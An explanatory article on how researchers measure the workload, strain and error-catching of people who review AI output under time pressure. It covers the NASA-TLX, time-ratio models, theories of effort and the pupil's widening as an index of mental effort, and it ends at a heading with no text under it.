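# Measuring the workload and strain of people who review AI output under time pressure

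## What are workload and strain in someone who reviews AI output?

Many AI systems produce work that a person has to check before it takes effect, such as program code, draft letters or payments. A reviewer, or overseer, is someone who checks, approves, corrects or stops an AI system's output or actions. Researchers who study this work borrow most of their concepts and instruments from human factors, a discipline that began with the study of pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators. They want to know how hard the reviewer is working, how the reviewer feels, and whether the reviewer catches errors. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one can leave the other two unanswered.

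Take a software developer at four o'clock, with a release due at half past five. Coding agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction) have put twelve changes in her queue. For each change she does roughly this:

1. She works out what the change is supposed to do, often from a request that somebody else wrote.
2. She reads the code and forms a picture of how it behaves.
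3. She looks for evidence: she runs the tests, opens other files that depend on the new code, and compares the agent's summary with the actual edits.
4. She decides whether to approve the change, correct it or send it back.
5. She drops that picture from her mind and starts on the next one.
6. At various points she waits, for the tests to finish or for an agent to rework something.

A reviewer in a hurry can stop looking for evidence very early without anyone noticing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. This assumption fails when the code contains a silent defect, an error that no test or warning reveals and that only the reviewer's own scrutiny can find.

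### Stress, strain and workload

The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (2017) defines mental stress as the total of all assessable outside influences that affect a person mentally, and mental strain as the immediate effect of that stress within the person. Strain depends on the person's current condition, such as their skills, mood or fatigue. This usage follows engineering, where stress is the load on a beam and strain is how the beam deforms, so stress in this sense is neither good nor bad.

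For the developer, the mental stress includes the queue, the deadline, the density of the code and the office noise. A colleague who knows the code better and slept well could feel less strain under the same stress. Strain also depends on what the person was doing beforehand. An annex to ISO's *Ergonomic principles related to mental work-load* (1991), the predecessor of the current standard, gives the example of reading, which normally raises strain but can lower it in someone who comes to it from long, intense discussions. A measure of the task alone, such as the number of lines in each change, is therefore a measure of stress, not strain.

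The meaning of "workload" is less settled. ISO uses it only as an umbrella term for the whole subject, and Babaei, Dingler and colleagues review the debates over it in research on human–computer interaction in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treat workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. It is easier to work with a narrower definition, in which workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Reviewing a change to the way customers log in, spread over forty files, takes up nearly all of the developer's capacity, while reviewing a corrected spelling on a help page takes up hardly any.

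Mental effort is the capacity a reviewer chooses to put into a task, which can be less than the task demands. At twenty past five, she may skim a login change in two minutes. A proper review would demand as much as it did earlier in the day, but she is putting in less effort. According to Hart and Staveland, people who consider their workload excessive may shed tasks, respond quickly or settle for a lower standard, even when the objective demands are low.

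Arousal is a person's general level of alertness and bodily activation (ISO's nearest term is "activation"), and people function best at a moderate level. Arousal can rise while workload stays the same. For example, a sharp message from her manager may make the developer's heart race as she checks the spelling correction. *Stress response*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives ISO's definition of such a state as heightened activation in a person who interprets the demands as a threat to their goals or values. This makes it harder to infer workload from bodily signs, since a fast pulse may be a response to the code or to the manager.

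Mental fatigue builds up over prolonged mental work and lowers the willingness or ability to invest effort. ISO distinguishes it from "fatigue-like states" such as monotony and reduced vigilance, which come from situations with little variety. The two feel similar, but people recover from fatigue through rest, whereas fatigue-like states usually fade soon after the task or the surroundings change. If the developer feels dull after reviewing thirty near-identical changes but feels alert again as soon as she gets a design problem, she was probably bored rather than fatigued.

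### The demands of supervising an agent

So far the developer has been checking finished work. Suppose she also has an agent running in another window, repairing the release script and stopping now and then for her permission. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of supervision demands a lot of memory and attention, and that current interfaces offer little help.

Her work is difficult partly because she has several jobs at once. As a user, she wants the script repaired, but she is also supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. The material she would need for this is large and scattered, and includes the agent's written reasoning, its plan, the tools it selects and the inputs it passes to them, and its exchanges with other components. Much of it appears faster than she can read, and some of it can change or disappear before she gets to it.

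When the agent stops and requests permission to delete a directory, she has to recall what it is trying to do, what it has already done, where it is in the plan and what else uses that directory. She has to hold all of this in working memory, the small store of information that people keep in mind while using it, along with the login change. She also needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which is perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the system. Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research on automation, which found that people lose situation awareness as they shift from doing a task to watching it. A supervisor of a mostly reliable agent spends most of the time watching, then has to engage deeply at a few moments with little notice.

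Mitchell and colleagues also use the term "approval fatigue" for users who face one permission request after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term describes behaviour without specifying its cause, which in ISO's vocabulary could be either fatigue or monotony. These have different remedies, so while the cause is unknown, it is sensible to recommend both enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, as they do. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments and developers' accounts of their own work, and contains no new measurements of workload. Its list of demands is therefore better used to decide where to measure workload than to judge how large it is.

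### Three families of measure

Researchers cannot observe workload directly, so they infer it from self-report, behaviour and physiology. Self-reports come from questionnaires, interviews and surveys, including a survey on "AI brain fry", a label for mental exhaustion from work with AI. Behavioural measures include how long a review takes, how often the reviewer overrules the system and how quickly they respond to a side task. Physiological measures include heart rate, brain activity and pupil size, which increases slightly under mental demand.

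Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, reviewed 87 experiments on software interfaces and found no dominant method for measuring cognitive load. The most common were performance measures (19%), the NASA-TLX questionnaire (12%) and eye fixations (11%), the short periods when the gaze rests on one place. Cognitive load is a concept from research on learning that overlaps with workload but puts more weight on what people learn and less on how an operator copes.

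How precise a measure must be depends on its use. KAN's *Mental workload*, an article from a German commission for occupational safety and standardization, explains that ISO requires the highest precision for data that will guide the design of work, and accepts moderate precision for screening that only locates problem areas. A rough measure is enough for a manager to find which of five teams has too long a queue, but not to decide when a particular reviewer should stop for the day.

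### The NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index is the best-known self-report measure of workload. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s over three years and more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. A person rates a task on six scales by marking a line divided into 20 equal intervals for each one, and the experimenter converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100.

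The ratings alone do not show which of the six things made the task a burden. In the full procedure, as NASA describes it in the manual for the computerized version, the person therefore also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times the person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. If $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the overall score is

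$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

The table shows invented scores for the developer and for a colleague who has no deadline but is stuck on one baffling change. Weights are in brackets.

| Scale | What the person rates | Developer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering and searching that the task required | 80 (4) | 95 (5) |
| Physical demand | Physical activity that the task required | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
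| Temporal demand | Time pressure felt because of the pace | 90 (5) | 25 (1) |
| Performance | Own success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 (1) | 50 (2) |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to reach that level | 70 (3) | 80 (4) |
| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation and stress, as against contentment | 55 (2) | 70 (3) |
| **Overall score** | | **75** | **75** |

Both score 75, but for nearly opposite reasons. More time would help the developer but do little for her colleague. Hart and Staveland noted that two comparable ratings can reflect different underlying phenomena, so they wanted researchers to keep the separate scales for diagnosis.

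Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average, called the "raw TLX". For the developer, that gives 57 instead of 75. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found a similar gap in real answers, though from a very small sample. Seven people who completed the full version after reading a chart averaged 65 with weights and 52 without, because they gave the most weight to mental and temporal demand. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, of which 29 compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she concluded that researchers can, it seems, use either version.

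The temporal-demand scale deserves separate attention when reviewers are in a hurry. In 16 experiments with an earlier set of nine factors, Hart and Staveland found that people named time pressure as the most important ingredient of workload. Yet across all the data, ratings of time pressure accounted for only 36% of the variance in ratings of overall workload. The share was 13% in flight simulations and 55% in simulations of supervisory control, where a person oversees an automated process. In those supervisory-control simulations, the experimenters deliberately varied the time pressure. The scale is therefore probably most informative where the pace changes, as it does in a review queue before a release. However, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo point out that a result on one scale supports conclusions only about that scale, not about task load as a whole.

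The questionnaire relies on memory, which is an important limit for this kind of work. Hart and Staveland note that the experience of each moment gives way to that of the next. If the developer fills in the form at half past five, her answer may mostly reflect the last two changes. Watching a recording helps. According to NASA, ratings that people gave later while watching a replay of their work agreed closely with those they gave during the task, in both a helicopter simulation and a supervisory-control simulation. These results provide little evidence about how well people remember their work at the end of an afternoon without a replay.

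She could instead rate each change as she finishes it. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's online study, the ratings alone took a median of 81 seconds. At that speed, rating twelve changes would take about 16 of her 90 minutes and add to the time pressure the ratings are meant to record, though she would presumably get faster with practice. She would still have only one number per change, which wouldn't show whether the hard part was the reading, the decision or the wait.

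Hart found no agreed "redline" above which workload becomes excessive, so a score of 75 doesn't necessarily mean "too much". She also warned that people adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks they meet. Comparing the same person under different conditions is safer than comparing different people.

### Time pressure and delay

People are under time pressure when the time a task needs approaches or exceeds the time available. If the developer has 90 minutes to review twelve changes and needs ten minutes for each, she needs 120 minutes, so the ratio of time needed to time available is 1.33. The temporal-demand scale measures how much time pressure she feels, which may be more or less than one would expect from the ratio.

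Delay, or latency, is the time between a person's input and the system's response. It can occur without time pressure. If she sends a change back on a quiet morning and the agent takes four minutes to rework it, she can use the wait to rest. Delay can also create time pressure. If she sends back three changes this afternoon and waits for each one, she loses 12 minutes and the ratio rises to 1.54. If she starts on another change instead, she saves the time but has to keep two changes in mind and return to the first one later. None of the six TLX scales measures waiting directly, so a tedious wait might show up under frustration or not at all.

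### Hard work and good review

Knowing the developer's workload and strain is not enough to tell whether she catches the errors. She might work at her limit and find every defect, or comfortably approve all twelve changes and miss the defect that matters. Hart reports that TLX ratings may or may not move together with performance. Researchers call it dissociation when such measures don't move together. People can perform well on a difficult task even when it places an unacceptable burden on them. They can also find an apparently undemanding watch-keeping task very burdensome because it is boring.

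The TLX performance scale does not close this gap, because it records how successful people believe they were. A silent defect gives no warning, so a reviewer who misses one may honestly rate her performance as good. Some people also infer that the workload must have been low from the fact that the task went well, a habit NASA mentions in its instructions to participants.

Testing whether the developer catches errors requires knowing where the errors are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds. They also suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They concede that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to the measure once it has consequences for them. Planted errors are the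 more direct test, because a fast approval may mean only that the change was easy. But counting missed errors does not show why the developer missed them. She may have been overloaded or tired, she may have had capacity to spare and chosen not to use it, or she may never have known enough about the login system to see the problem. A shorter queue would not help in the last case.

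## What do theories of workload predict when time is short or the system is slow?

Theories of workload are meant to predict when a reviewer will be overloaded and when she will hold back effort. To compare them, suppose an AI system at an online shop drafts decisions on refund claims, and a reviewer checks each draft before the shop pays. She reads the customer's complaint, compares the amount with the order record and looks up the refund rules. This takes her 90 seconds when she isn't hurrying.

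### One pool of capacity

Kahneman (1973) argued in *Attention and Effort* that people have a limited capacity for mental work at any one time, but can divide it quite freely among their activities. Earlier theories had attributed the limit to a bottleneck, a stage of processing that handles one thing at a time. Kahneman accepted that bottlenecks exist, but thought they left too much unexplained, such as why a driver stops chatting before turning into traffic.

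Kahneman argued that the task controls effort far more than the will does. Once a reviewer decides to check a claim, the claim largely determines how hard she works. She can stop, or put in less effort than the claim requires, but Kahneman thought that people cannot put in much more than a task's standard amount. Even that amount leaves some errors. As demands rise, effort increases by less than it should, so errors become more frequent well before capacity runs out. People also have less spare capacity to monitor their surroundings.

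In this theory, time pressure raises effort at each moment. Kahneman notes that a two-mile walk uses more energy in total than a 60-yard dash, but the dash is harder while it lasts. Most reading is like walking. He adds that joggers who go slightly faster than their natural pace feel disproportionately more strain. If the reviewer cuts her time on a claim from 90 seconds to 80, the theory predicts that she will work harder each second and still make a few more mistakes. It also predicts that she will be more likely to overlook something outside the claim, such as a fraud warning in the corner of the screen.

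Effort can stay high during a wait if a person is holding something in short-term memory. What they hold fades unless they keep rehearsing it, so a task that loads memory has time pressure built in. In one of Kahneman's experiments, people heard four digits at one per second, paused for a second, and then repeated the digits with 1 added to each. Meanwhile they watched a stream of flashing letters for a K. They were especially likely to miss the K around the pause, when they were neither listening nor speaking. Similarly, a reviewer who has worked out half of a refund in her head has to keep rehearsing it while she waits for the order record to load. If she has finished one claim and is waiting for the next, her effort should drop.

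### Several pools

Kahneman knew that two tasks can also interfere because both need the same eyes or hands. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens made this kind of conflict central to his theory of multiple resources, in which people have several partly separate capacities and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same ones. He distinguished seeing from hearing, words from spatial information, and perceiving and thinking from responding. In *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*, Cain describes a general move in the field from a single pool to multiple resources, but adds that people may still experience their workload as one quantity.

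The prediction for a hurried reviewer depends on what else she is doing. A written message from a colleague competes with the complaint she is reading for both her eyes and her understanding of language. A spoken message leaves her eyes free but still competes for her understanding of language. A glance at a progress bar should interfere little. Similarly, if she is keeping a customer's story in mind while a record loads, reading the news should disrupt her memory of it more than stretching her legs would.

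Multiple resource theory also helps explain why no instrument registers every kind of workload. Cain summarises flight-simulator experiments in which Wierwille and colleagues raised one kind of demand at a time. Only 5 of 20 measures suited the task when the demand was physical control of the aircraft, and only 7 of 14 were sensitive when it was perception. In *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017), people blinked less as the load rose in heavily visual tasks, but blink counts had no significant correlation with workload ratings in a communications task with less to look at. A researcher who only counted blinks could easily miss the load on a reviewer listening to recorded calls.

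### Time needed over time available

Some researchers used to measure workload by time and others by intensity, meaning the amount of information a person has to process. Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load*, studied both in a simulation of air traffic control and proposed that they come down to one quantity. More information takes longer to process, so intensity counts through the time it requires:

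$$\text{load} = \frac{\text{time needed to process the information}}{\text{time available for the decision}}$$

In their model, this ratio determines both how much workload people report and how well they perform. Dahn, Hendy and Cain, in *Evaluating Operator Loading During System Design*, build the ratio into simulation software and go further, claiming that every factor affecting workload can be reduced to its effect on time pressure. They still allow that fatigue, anxiety and similar states may have a more diffuse influence. Some independent support comes from *Operator work load*, which reports a test on a large interactive computer system and found the ratio for each subtask to be a significant and easily used measure of load.

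With 30 claims an hour at 90 seconds each, the reviewer needs 2,700 of her 3,600 seconds, or 75%. With 45 claims she needs 4,050 seconds, or 112.5%, which is more checking than she can do in an hour. Dahn and colleagues call all the tasks a person has the demand load, and the tasks the person can actually perform the operator load. The reviewer's operator load can't exceed 100% of her capacity, so the other 7.5 minutes of checking have to be done later, done faster or left out.

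The ratio also changes within a single claim. Dahn and colleagues calculate it at each moment by dividing the processing time still needed by the time left before the deadline. Suppose that a claim is due in two minutes:

- If she starts at once, the ratio is 90/120, or 75%. After 30 seconds of work it is 60/90, or 67%.
- If a colleague first interrupts her for 40 seconds, the ratio is 90/80, or 112.5%. After 30 seconds of work it is 60/50, or 120%, and after another 30 it is 30/20, or 150%.

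Steady work relieves the pressure as long as the reviewer needs less than 100% of the time she has left. If she needs more than that, the pressure grows even though she is making progress. A short interruption when she has little time to spare can therefore change how the rest of the review feels.

People become more efficient with practice, as Bainbridge notes in *Processes underlying human performance* (republished 2021), so the time needed per claim can fall, and workload may fall with it. If after a month the reviewer needs only 70 seconds per claim, with no loss of quality, 45 claims will take 87.5% of the hour. A manager who still uses last month's figure of 90 seconds will wrongly think the reviewer is overloaded.

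### Spending effort or lowering the goal

Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control, summarised in 1cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, describes two levels of control. At the lower level, people do well-learned tasks more or less automatically. When demands exceed what this level can handle, an "effort monitor" detects the problem and a higher, supervisory level takes over. The person can then put in more effort, which protects performance but adds strain, or settle for a lower goal. Extra effort works for a while, but performance still declines if the stress is intense and lasts long enough.

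People can also cope in ways that take less effort than simply trying harder. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) says that people under stress often attend only to the cues that matter for the task, which gives them some protection until the stress grows or continues for too long. Bainbridge's *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load* (republished 2021) suggests that as demands rise, people switch to methods that take less mental work for each part of the task. Workload then rises unevenly, and may even drop when somebody changes method. For example, the reviewer might stop reading complaints in full and look only at the product, the date and the amount.

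Suppose that three of the 45 claims she gets each hour contain silent defects and that her unhurried check finds 80% of these. At that standard she would miss an average of 0.6 defects an hour. The table compares her main options for handling the 45 claims.

| Option | Effort | Feeling | Errors she misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim in 80 seconds | Higher throughout, with no gaps between claims | Rushed, later tired | Somewhat more than 0.6, and rising as she tires |
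| Take 90 seconds and let the queue grow | As before | Calm if claims can wait, pressed if deadlines are near | About 0.5, with five claims still unchecked |
| Approve five claims unread | As before on the other 40 | Relieved, perhaps uneasy | About 0.9 |
| Skip a ten-second look at the refund rules | As before or lower | Relieved | 1.2, if that look accounts for a quarter of the errors she finds |

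Letting the queue grow is the best option for accuracy, but only while claims can wait. After eight hours she will have 40 claims left over, more than she could clear in half a morning's slack at the old rate of 30 an hour. If each claim has a deadline, she will eventually have to speed up or leave things out.

Both ways of skipping checks save enough time, but they can differ in how many errors she misses. If she approves five random claims unread, she misses one ninth of the errors she would have found, while if she skips the rules, she misses the errors she would have found by looking at them. Approving the five claims unread therefore does less harm whenever more than a ninth of the errors she finds come from looking at the rules. Few reviewers would see it that way, because looking at everything briefly probably feels more responsible than leaving five claims unread. She could also try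 to pick five claims that look safe, but a claim with a silent defect can look safe too.

Hockey's theory suggests that people will maintain their performance on the goals they care about most and let it decline on others. If a reviewer's manager sees how many claims she finishes but nobody sees how many errors she misses, she has good reason to keep her count up.

### What waiting should do

Waiting can let a reviewer rest, use up her time, make her hold information in memory, or tempt her to switch to something else. Which effect should be strongest depends mostly on how much spare time she has and at what point in the claim the wait occurs.

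Suppose she has to wait for an order record to load for each claim and can do nothing else in the meantime. At 30 claims an hour she has 30 seconds to spare per claim, so a 20-second wait raises the ratio from 75% to 92%, and a 40-second wait raises it to 108%. At 45 claims an hour the ratio is already above 100% without any wait, so even a delay she could absorb at 30 claims an hour makes the overload worse. Each second of waiting per claim adds 1.25 percentage points.

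A wait should rest the reviewer more than it strains her when she has time to spare and the wait comes between claims, so that she has nothing to remember. It should help more if she knows how long it will last, because she can then stop watching the screen. She may still find it frustrating if she wants to finish and go home, even though she is putting in almost no effort.

Memory load should be the main effect when a wait interrupts a reviewer's judgement. For a few seconds she can hold the half-finished calculation in her head, which takes effort. If the wait is much longer, she will probably let it go and work it out again afterwards, which takes extra time. Writing down the partial result would reduce both the effort and the extra time.

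Switching to another claim during a wait becomes more attractive as waits get longer. If a reviewer needs 25 seconds in total to get into another claim and later pick up the first one again, switching saves her 35 seconds during a 60-second wait but loses her 10 during a 15-second wait. Even when switching saves time, it can make the work feel harder. In Dahn and colleagues' simulation, people generally finish a nearly completed task before starting another, and take on a new task only if it is compatible with the current one. A reviewer who follows these rules will stay with a claim she has almost decided and leave one she has barely opened.

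Delay creates a further difficulty when the reviewer is steering a system rather than checking its finished output. Wickens notes in *Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation* that pilots control a system with time lags, so they have to predict what it will do. A reviewer who corrects an agent and sees the result four minutes later also has to predict, whereas on a quick system she could look at the result. If she wrongly guesses that the agent has misunderstood, she may send a second correction that conflicts with the first.

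### Why measures dissociate

In 1988, Yeh and Wickens proposed a theory of when performance and self-reported workload should diverge. They argued that performance depends on how many mental resources people devote to their tasks, how efficiently they use them, and how much the tasks compete for the same resources. In their theory, self-reported workload depends on the amount of resources devoted and the demands on working memory. The two measures should therefore diverge when something changes these factors to different degrees.

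A bonus for each error found might make the reviewer try harder, so that she performs better but reports a higher workload. Checking two easy claims at once loads working memory, so she may rate it as harder than checking one difficult claim, even though she makes fewer mistakes. Reading messages and complaints at the same time may harm her accuracy, because the two tasks compete, without making the work feel much harder, so her ratings would do little to reveal the errors.

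A similar problem affects physiological measures. Studies of workload tend to link larger pupils with worse performance, while studies of fatigue link them with better performance. To explain this, *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* (Pütz, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) proposes that pupil size follows the effort people invest, while performance depends on both effort and demand. In a toy calculation where performance is effort divided by demand, raising demand from 1.0 to 1.5 and effort from 0.60 to 0.75 lowers performance from 0.60 to 0.50. Performance falls by the same amount if demand stays at 1.0 and a tired reviewer's effort drops from 0.60 to 0.50. The reviewer's pupils would be larger in the first case and smaller in the second.

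They also separate the effort people invest from the effort they feel. Both usually rise when a task gets harder, but tired people often invest less effort while feeling that the task requires more. A reviewer at the end of a long shift might therefore report great effort while her pupil size indicates very little, and both measures could be right.

Pütz and colleagues tested their account on 50 people who watched 15 gauges for ten blocks of nine minutes and clicked when a gauge reached its limit. Controlling for the level of demand, people responded faster when their pupils were larger, as expected. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, usually falls with effort, so higher variability should have gone with slower responses, but it went with faster ones. The study therefore supports the account only for pupils. It also measured how quickly people noticed a visible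 event, which differs considerably from finding an error that nothing on the screen points to.

At least one study of work with AI has found a dissociation that Yeh and Wickens's theory does not obviously predict. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs with and without a chatbot, and press a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. The students pressed the button 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, which suggests a higher workload, but their workload ratings did not change. Under the theory, the ratings should also have risen if dividing attention between the code and the chatbot loaded working memory. White and colleagues conclude that the students misjudged their own effort. They may be right, but 20 people are too few to rule out a modest change in the ratings.

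The most worrying case is the reviewer who has stopped checking. Suppose she now spends 20 seconds on each claim, enough to glance at the amount and click "approve". Forty-five claims take her 15 minutes, and her ratio is 25%. She makes little effort, so her pupils should stay small and she should respond quickly to a side task. She can truthfully report low mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and she may believe that she is performing well.

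These readings may all be correct. In Kahneman's terms, effort depends on the task a person is actually doing, and she has switched from a hard task to an easy one. In Hockey's terms, she has lowered her goal to one she can reach comfortably, so she doesn't need to try harder. An expert who can check a claim in 20 seconds might produce the same readings. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting errors in the claims. Some people who give up also feel guilty or anxious, which might show in their ratings or pulse, but it would be unwise to count on it.

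### Testing the theories against each other

The theories all predict that too little time makes reviewing worse, so an experiment that only shortens the deadline won't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on more specific questions.

The theories differ on whether people can try harder if they want to. Kahneman and his colleagues paid or fined people ten cents on some trials of an experiment and two cents on others. The larger sum had a marginal effect on pupil size in an easy task and none in a harder one. Kahneman called the result far from conclusive, and the stakes were small. Hockey's theory gives people more control over their effort, and Pütz and colleagues cite studies in which higher rewards restored tired people's performance and enlarged their pupils. These findings may be compatible, because Kahneman thought that people can't put in much more than a task's standard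 effort but can put in less. A bonus should then help a reviewer who has slackened and do little for one who is already fully engaged.

The theories also disagree about tasks that take equal time. Thirty claims at 90 seconds each and 90 claims at 30 seconds each both fill 75% of an hour, so the time ratio predicts the same load. Kahneman's theory predicts more effort at each moment for the set that puts more into short-term memory, probably the long claims. A defender of the ratio could answer that fading memory shortens the time available, but that reply is fair only if the defender can say beforehand how long the memory will last.

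The single-pool and multiple-pool theories differ on how much a second sensory channel helps. If capacity is one general pool, having a system read its summary aloud should help the reviewer only by sparing her from looking in two places. Wickens's theory predicts a further benefit from using hearing as well as sight. The theories also differ on what happens when the ratio is far above 100%. If the shop sends 60 claims an hour, the ratio reaches 150%, and on the simplest reading of the formula her reported workload should keep rising. Hockey and Bainbridge allow it to fall once she changes her method or her goal. Dahn and colleagues also allow for changes of strategy under time pressure, so the theories differ less here than the formula alone suggests.

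Critics have a more basic objection, that "resources" can explain any result after the fact. A theorist can say that two tasks share a resource if they interfere and use different ones if they don't. Similarly, if performance holds up, the theorist can say the person tried harder, and if it collapses, that capacity ran out. In 1984 the psychologist David Navon compared resources to the stone in the folk tale about stone soup, which gets the credit for a soup made entirely from the other ingredients. Bruya and Tang (2018), in *Is attention really effort?*, argue that Kahneman never clearly defined effort, and that his approach has shaped research so thoroughly that people rarely question it.

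Kahneman answered the objection by measuring effort separately from performance, mainly through pupil size. This helps because an experiment can then show that performance dropped without any change in effort. But stress also widens the pupils, and Kahneman accepted that investigators have to rule out such causes each time. Multiple-resource theorists can answer the objection by fixing a short list of resources in advance and predicting which tasks will interfere with each other. Their theory becomes untestable only if they add a new resource whenever a prediction fails.

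Dahn and colleagues concede that there is no reliable way to compute a person's processing capacity, or the amount of information in most decisions, so they use decision time as a substitute. Anyone with a clock can calculate the time ratio, but researchers have to time careful reviews beforehand to establish the "time needed". If they take it from the same hurried session that the ratio is supposed to explain, a reviewer who skips half her checks will appear to have needed less time.

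Compensatory control is the hardest of the theories to refute, because it allows performance either to hold up or to fall. But it does predict that if a reviewer near her limit gets 50% more claims and still finds the same share of planted errors, the extra load should affect her in other ways, such as greater effort, a neglected side task or fatigue later in the day. An experiment that measured all of these and found no such effects would count against the theory, but measuring only her accuracy can't test this prediction.

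## Why does the pupil widen with mental effort, and how is the change measured?

Pupil size, Kahneman's main measure of effort, changes within seconds, so an experimenter can see when effort rose during a task. But hard mental work widens the pupil by only up to about half a millimetre, while changes in light can widen it by about six. Most of the work in measuring effort this way is separating its effect on the pupil from the larger effect of light.

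### From the brain to the pupil

Two muscles in the iris control the pupil's width. The sphincter circles the pupil and narrows it, while the dilator's fibres point outwards like spokes and widen it. Beatty (1980) explains in *A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload* that the muscles receive signals from opposite branches of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control. The parasympathetic branch, which dominates at rest, drives the sphincter, and the sympathetic branch, which prepares the body for action, drives the dilator.

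A diagram in *The Role of Automated Infrared Pupillometry in Traumatic Brain Injury* shows the nerve routes to the pupil's sphincter and dilator muscles. The sphincter's nerves start in the Edinger–Westphal nucleus, a group of cells in the midbrain, and pass through a relay behind the eye. The dilator's nerves leave the spinal cord near the base of the neck and run up through a relay in the neck. The pupil can therefore widen when the dilator pulls harder or the sphincter relaxes. Steinhauer and Roecklein report in the psychology chapter of *Standards in Pupillography* that both mechanisms contribute during mental effort.

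Most researchers explain the effect of a hard task roughly as follows:

1. Regions at the front of the brain, including the anterior cingulate cortex, detect that the task has become more demanding.
2. They send signals to the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, which fires a brief burst.
3. These cells release noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) across much of the brain, which makes relevant signals stand out better from background noise.
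4. At about the same time, the dilator receives a stronger signal and the sphincter a weaker one.
5. The pupil starts to widen a fraction of a second later.

The roles of the muscles and their nerves are well established, and so is the widening of the pupil during mental work in constant light. The role of the locus coeruleus is less certain. Its activity closely follows pupil size, but van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018), in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, think this is probably because both receive input from the same region of the lower brainstem. In that case, its activity could track the widening without causing it. Oliva (2018), however, in *Pupil size and search performance in low and high perceptual load*, attributes most dilation in constant light to noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus. Activity in cells that release acetylcholine, another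 chemical messenger, also tracks pupil size. The first step, in which the cortex detects the demand and signals for more effort, is a theory about how the brain allocates effort. Video of a reviewer's eye shows only the last step, so researchers have to infer the others.

The locus coeruleus has a slowly changing level of background activity, called tonic, and brief bursts, called phasic. Most of the evidence on how the two relate to attention comes from monkeys that had to respond to some signals and ignore others. According to Oliva, the monkeys made more false responses when tonic activity was high than when it was low, and their cells fired weaker bursts in response to targets. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe the bursts as strongest at an intermediate tonic level, which would make sense if a very drowsy animal also responds poorly.

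Researchers use baseline pupil size, the slowly changing size between demands, as a stand-in for tonic activity. They use the task-evoked pupil response, the small widening that follows a demand, as a stand-in for phasic activity. If phasic bursts depend on the tonic level, the same refund claim could produce a smaller response in a reviewer when she is drowsy or agitated, even if she finds it equally demanding.

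### The founding experiments

Hess and Polt published the first well-known experiment on pupils and mental arithmetic in 1964. Five people mentally solved four spoken multiplication problems, from 7 × 8 to 16 × 23. The researchers filmed the participants' pupils at two frames a second and compared the five frames before each question with the five just before the answer. The average pupil diameter increased by 10.8% for the easiest problem and by 21.6% for the hardest.

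Hess's sample of five people was very small, and critics also complained that he reported no statistical tests. *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess* (de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 182 engineering students, who pressed the space bar when they had solved each of twelve problems. Harder problems again produced larger pupils in the last seconds before the answer, and a larger maximum. But at a fixed time after the problem appeared, harder problems produced smaller pupils, presumably because pupils reach their peak size sooner on easy problems. An analyst who compares the first three seconds of every review could therefore rank the reviews in the wrong order of difficulty. Some of Hess's other claims held up less well, and the study found no support for his idea that men's and women's pupils respond differently to pictures of babies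 and nudes.

In a 1966 memory study by Kahneman and Beatty, students listened to strings of up to seven digits, paused for two seconds and then repeated them at one digit per second. Their pupils widened with each digit they heard and narrowed with each digit they spoke, so they were widest during the pause, and wider for longer strings. Their pupils widened more when they had to remember four words than four digits, and most when they had to add 1 to each of four digits before repeating them.

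Kahneman's experiment with flashing letters used this same adding task. Beatty reports that misses rose and fell during the task in the same pattern as pupil size did when people did the adding task alone. This is good evidence that pupil size reflects how much capacity a task uses, because the two measures have so little in common. If the same holds for refund claims, a reviewer's pupils should widen as she gathers the amount, the date and the relevant rule, and narrow as she types her decision.

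Beatty also compared the size of the response across different tasks. Deciding whether two letters matched gave the smallest response, and hard multiplications and long strings of digits gave much larger ones. He suggested that pupil size could provide a common scale for the workload of very different tasks, and argued for this further in an influential 1982 review. Such a scale would let an employer compare code review with letter writing, but it assumes that all these tasks draw on one general resource. If Wickens is right that there are several, two tasks could produce equal responses and still leave a person with different capacities to spare.

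In a 1966 experiment by Hakerem and Sutton, which Beatty reviewed, pupils widened when people detected a weak visual signal but not when they missed it. Something similar may be true of silent defects, in which case a reviewer's pupils could react when she notices that something is wrong but wouldn't reveal an error she had overlooked.

### Demand or effort?

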